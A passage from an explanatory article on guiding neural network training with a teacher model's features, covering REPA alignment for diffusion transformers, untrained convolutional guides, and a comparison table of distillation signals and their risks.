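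$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REPA}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\big(t_n,\ r(s_n)\big).$$

A large diffusion transformer trained with an added loss for matching a recognition model's features needed fewer than 400,000 steps to match the picture quality the same model reached after 7 million steps without the loss. The recognition model can't generate pictures, so it has no suitable output for the student to copy. Its features help because a generator also has to learn what is in a picture.

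In *What Matters for Representation Alignment?*, Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025) compared 27 recognition models as teachers. They found that a teacher's spatial structure, meaning which patches of a picture it represents as similar, predicted how much it helped much better than its classification accuracy did. Accuracy was a poor guide, although researchers had first assumed that the most accurate models would make the best teachers. Singh, Leng and colleagues then emphasised spatial structure by replacing the projector with a convolution and normalising the teacher's features across patches, and students learned faster still. Relational information within each picture therefore seems to matter most, although REPA delivers it by matching features patch by patch.

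The benefit may not last throughout training. *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* (2025) found that alignment speeds up early learning but later holds the generator back, and that switching it off partway gives better results. In the Gemma experiments, hints similarly seemed to improve the student's starting point more than its final ability.

### Guides that have learned nothing

A teacher's features reflect both what it has learned and how its architecture processes any input. Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, separated the two by using teachers with random weights. Their students were networks that normally train badly, such as fully connected networks, which overfit when classifying photographs. The student (the "target") learns its task while a CKA loss makes each of its layers resemble the corresponding layer of the frozen teacher (the "guide").

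A convolutional guide reduced a fully connected target network's overfitting on ImageNet even when the guide was untrained. An untrained guide has learned nothing about the images, so the benefit must have come from its architecture. For example, a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, and this affects which images it represents as similar even before training. Guidance at the start of training was enough, so the target could keep the benefit after the guide was removed.

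An untrained teacher had the opposite effect in the earlier attention experiments, making a vision transformer perform worse than one trained from scratch. The student and teacher had the same architecture, so the teacher had no useful bias to add. The two results also came from different teaching signals, so we can't attribute the difference to architecture alone.

The results with untrained guides also make some other gains harder to interpret. ResNet-50's hints may have helped transformers because of what ResNet-50 had learned about textures, or because it is convolutional. Repeating the experiment with an untrained ResNet-50 would help separate these explanations.

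### What each signal needs from the student

| Signal | What has to match | Main risk across designs |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | The classes or vocabulary | Training inputs that miss the student's own mistakes |
| Hidden features | The role of the layer, and its coordinates unless a projector converts them | Copying features that suit only the teacher's design |
| Relations between examples or patches | Which inputs or patches should be similar | Imposing a geometry that the student cannot use well |
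| Attention maps | A comparable way of mixing tokens | Copying a calculation that the student performs differently |

The results for relations are the hardest to reconcile. Matching distances and angles usually harmed image classifiers when teacher and student had different architectures, while CKA guidance helped fully connected networks and the spatial structure in REPA helped diffusion models. The difference may depend on how much the student needed help. The classifiers already trained well, so the teacher's geometry could easily interfere with their own. The fully connected networks lacked a good geometry, and the diffusion models were slow to develop one.
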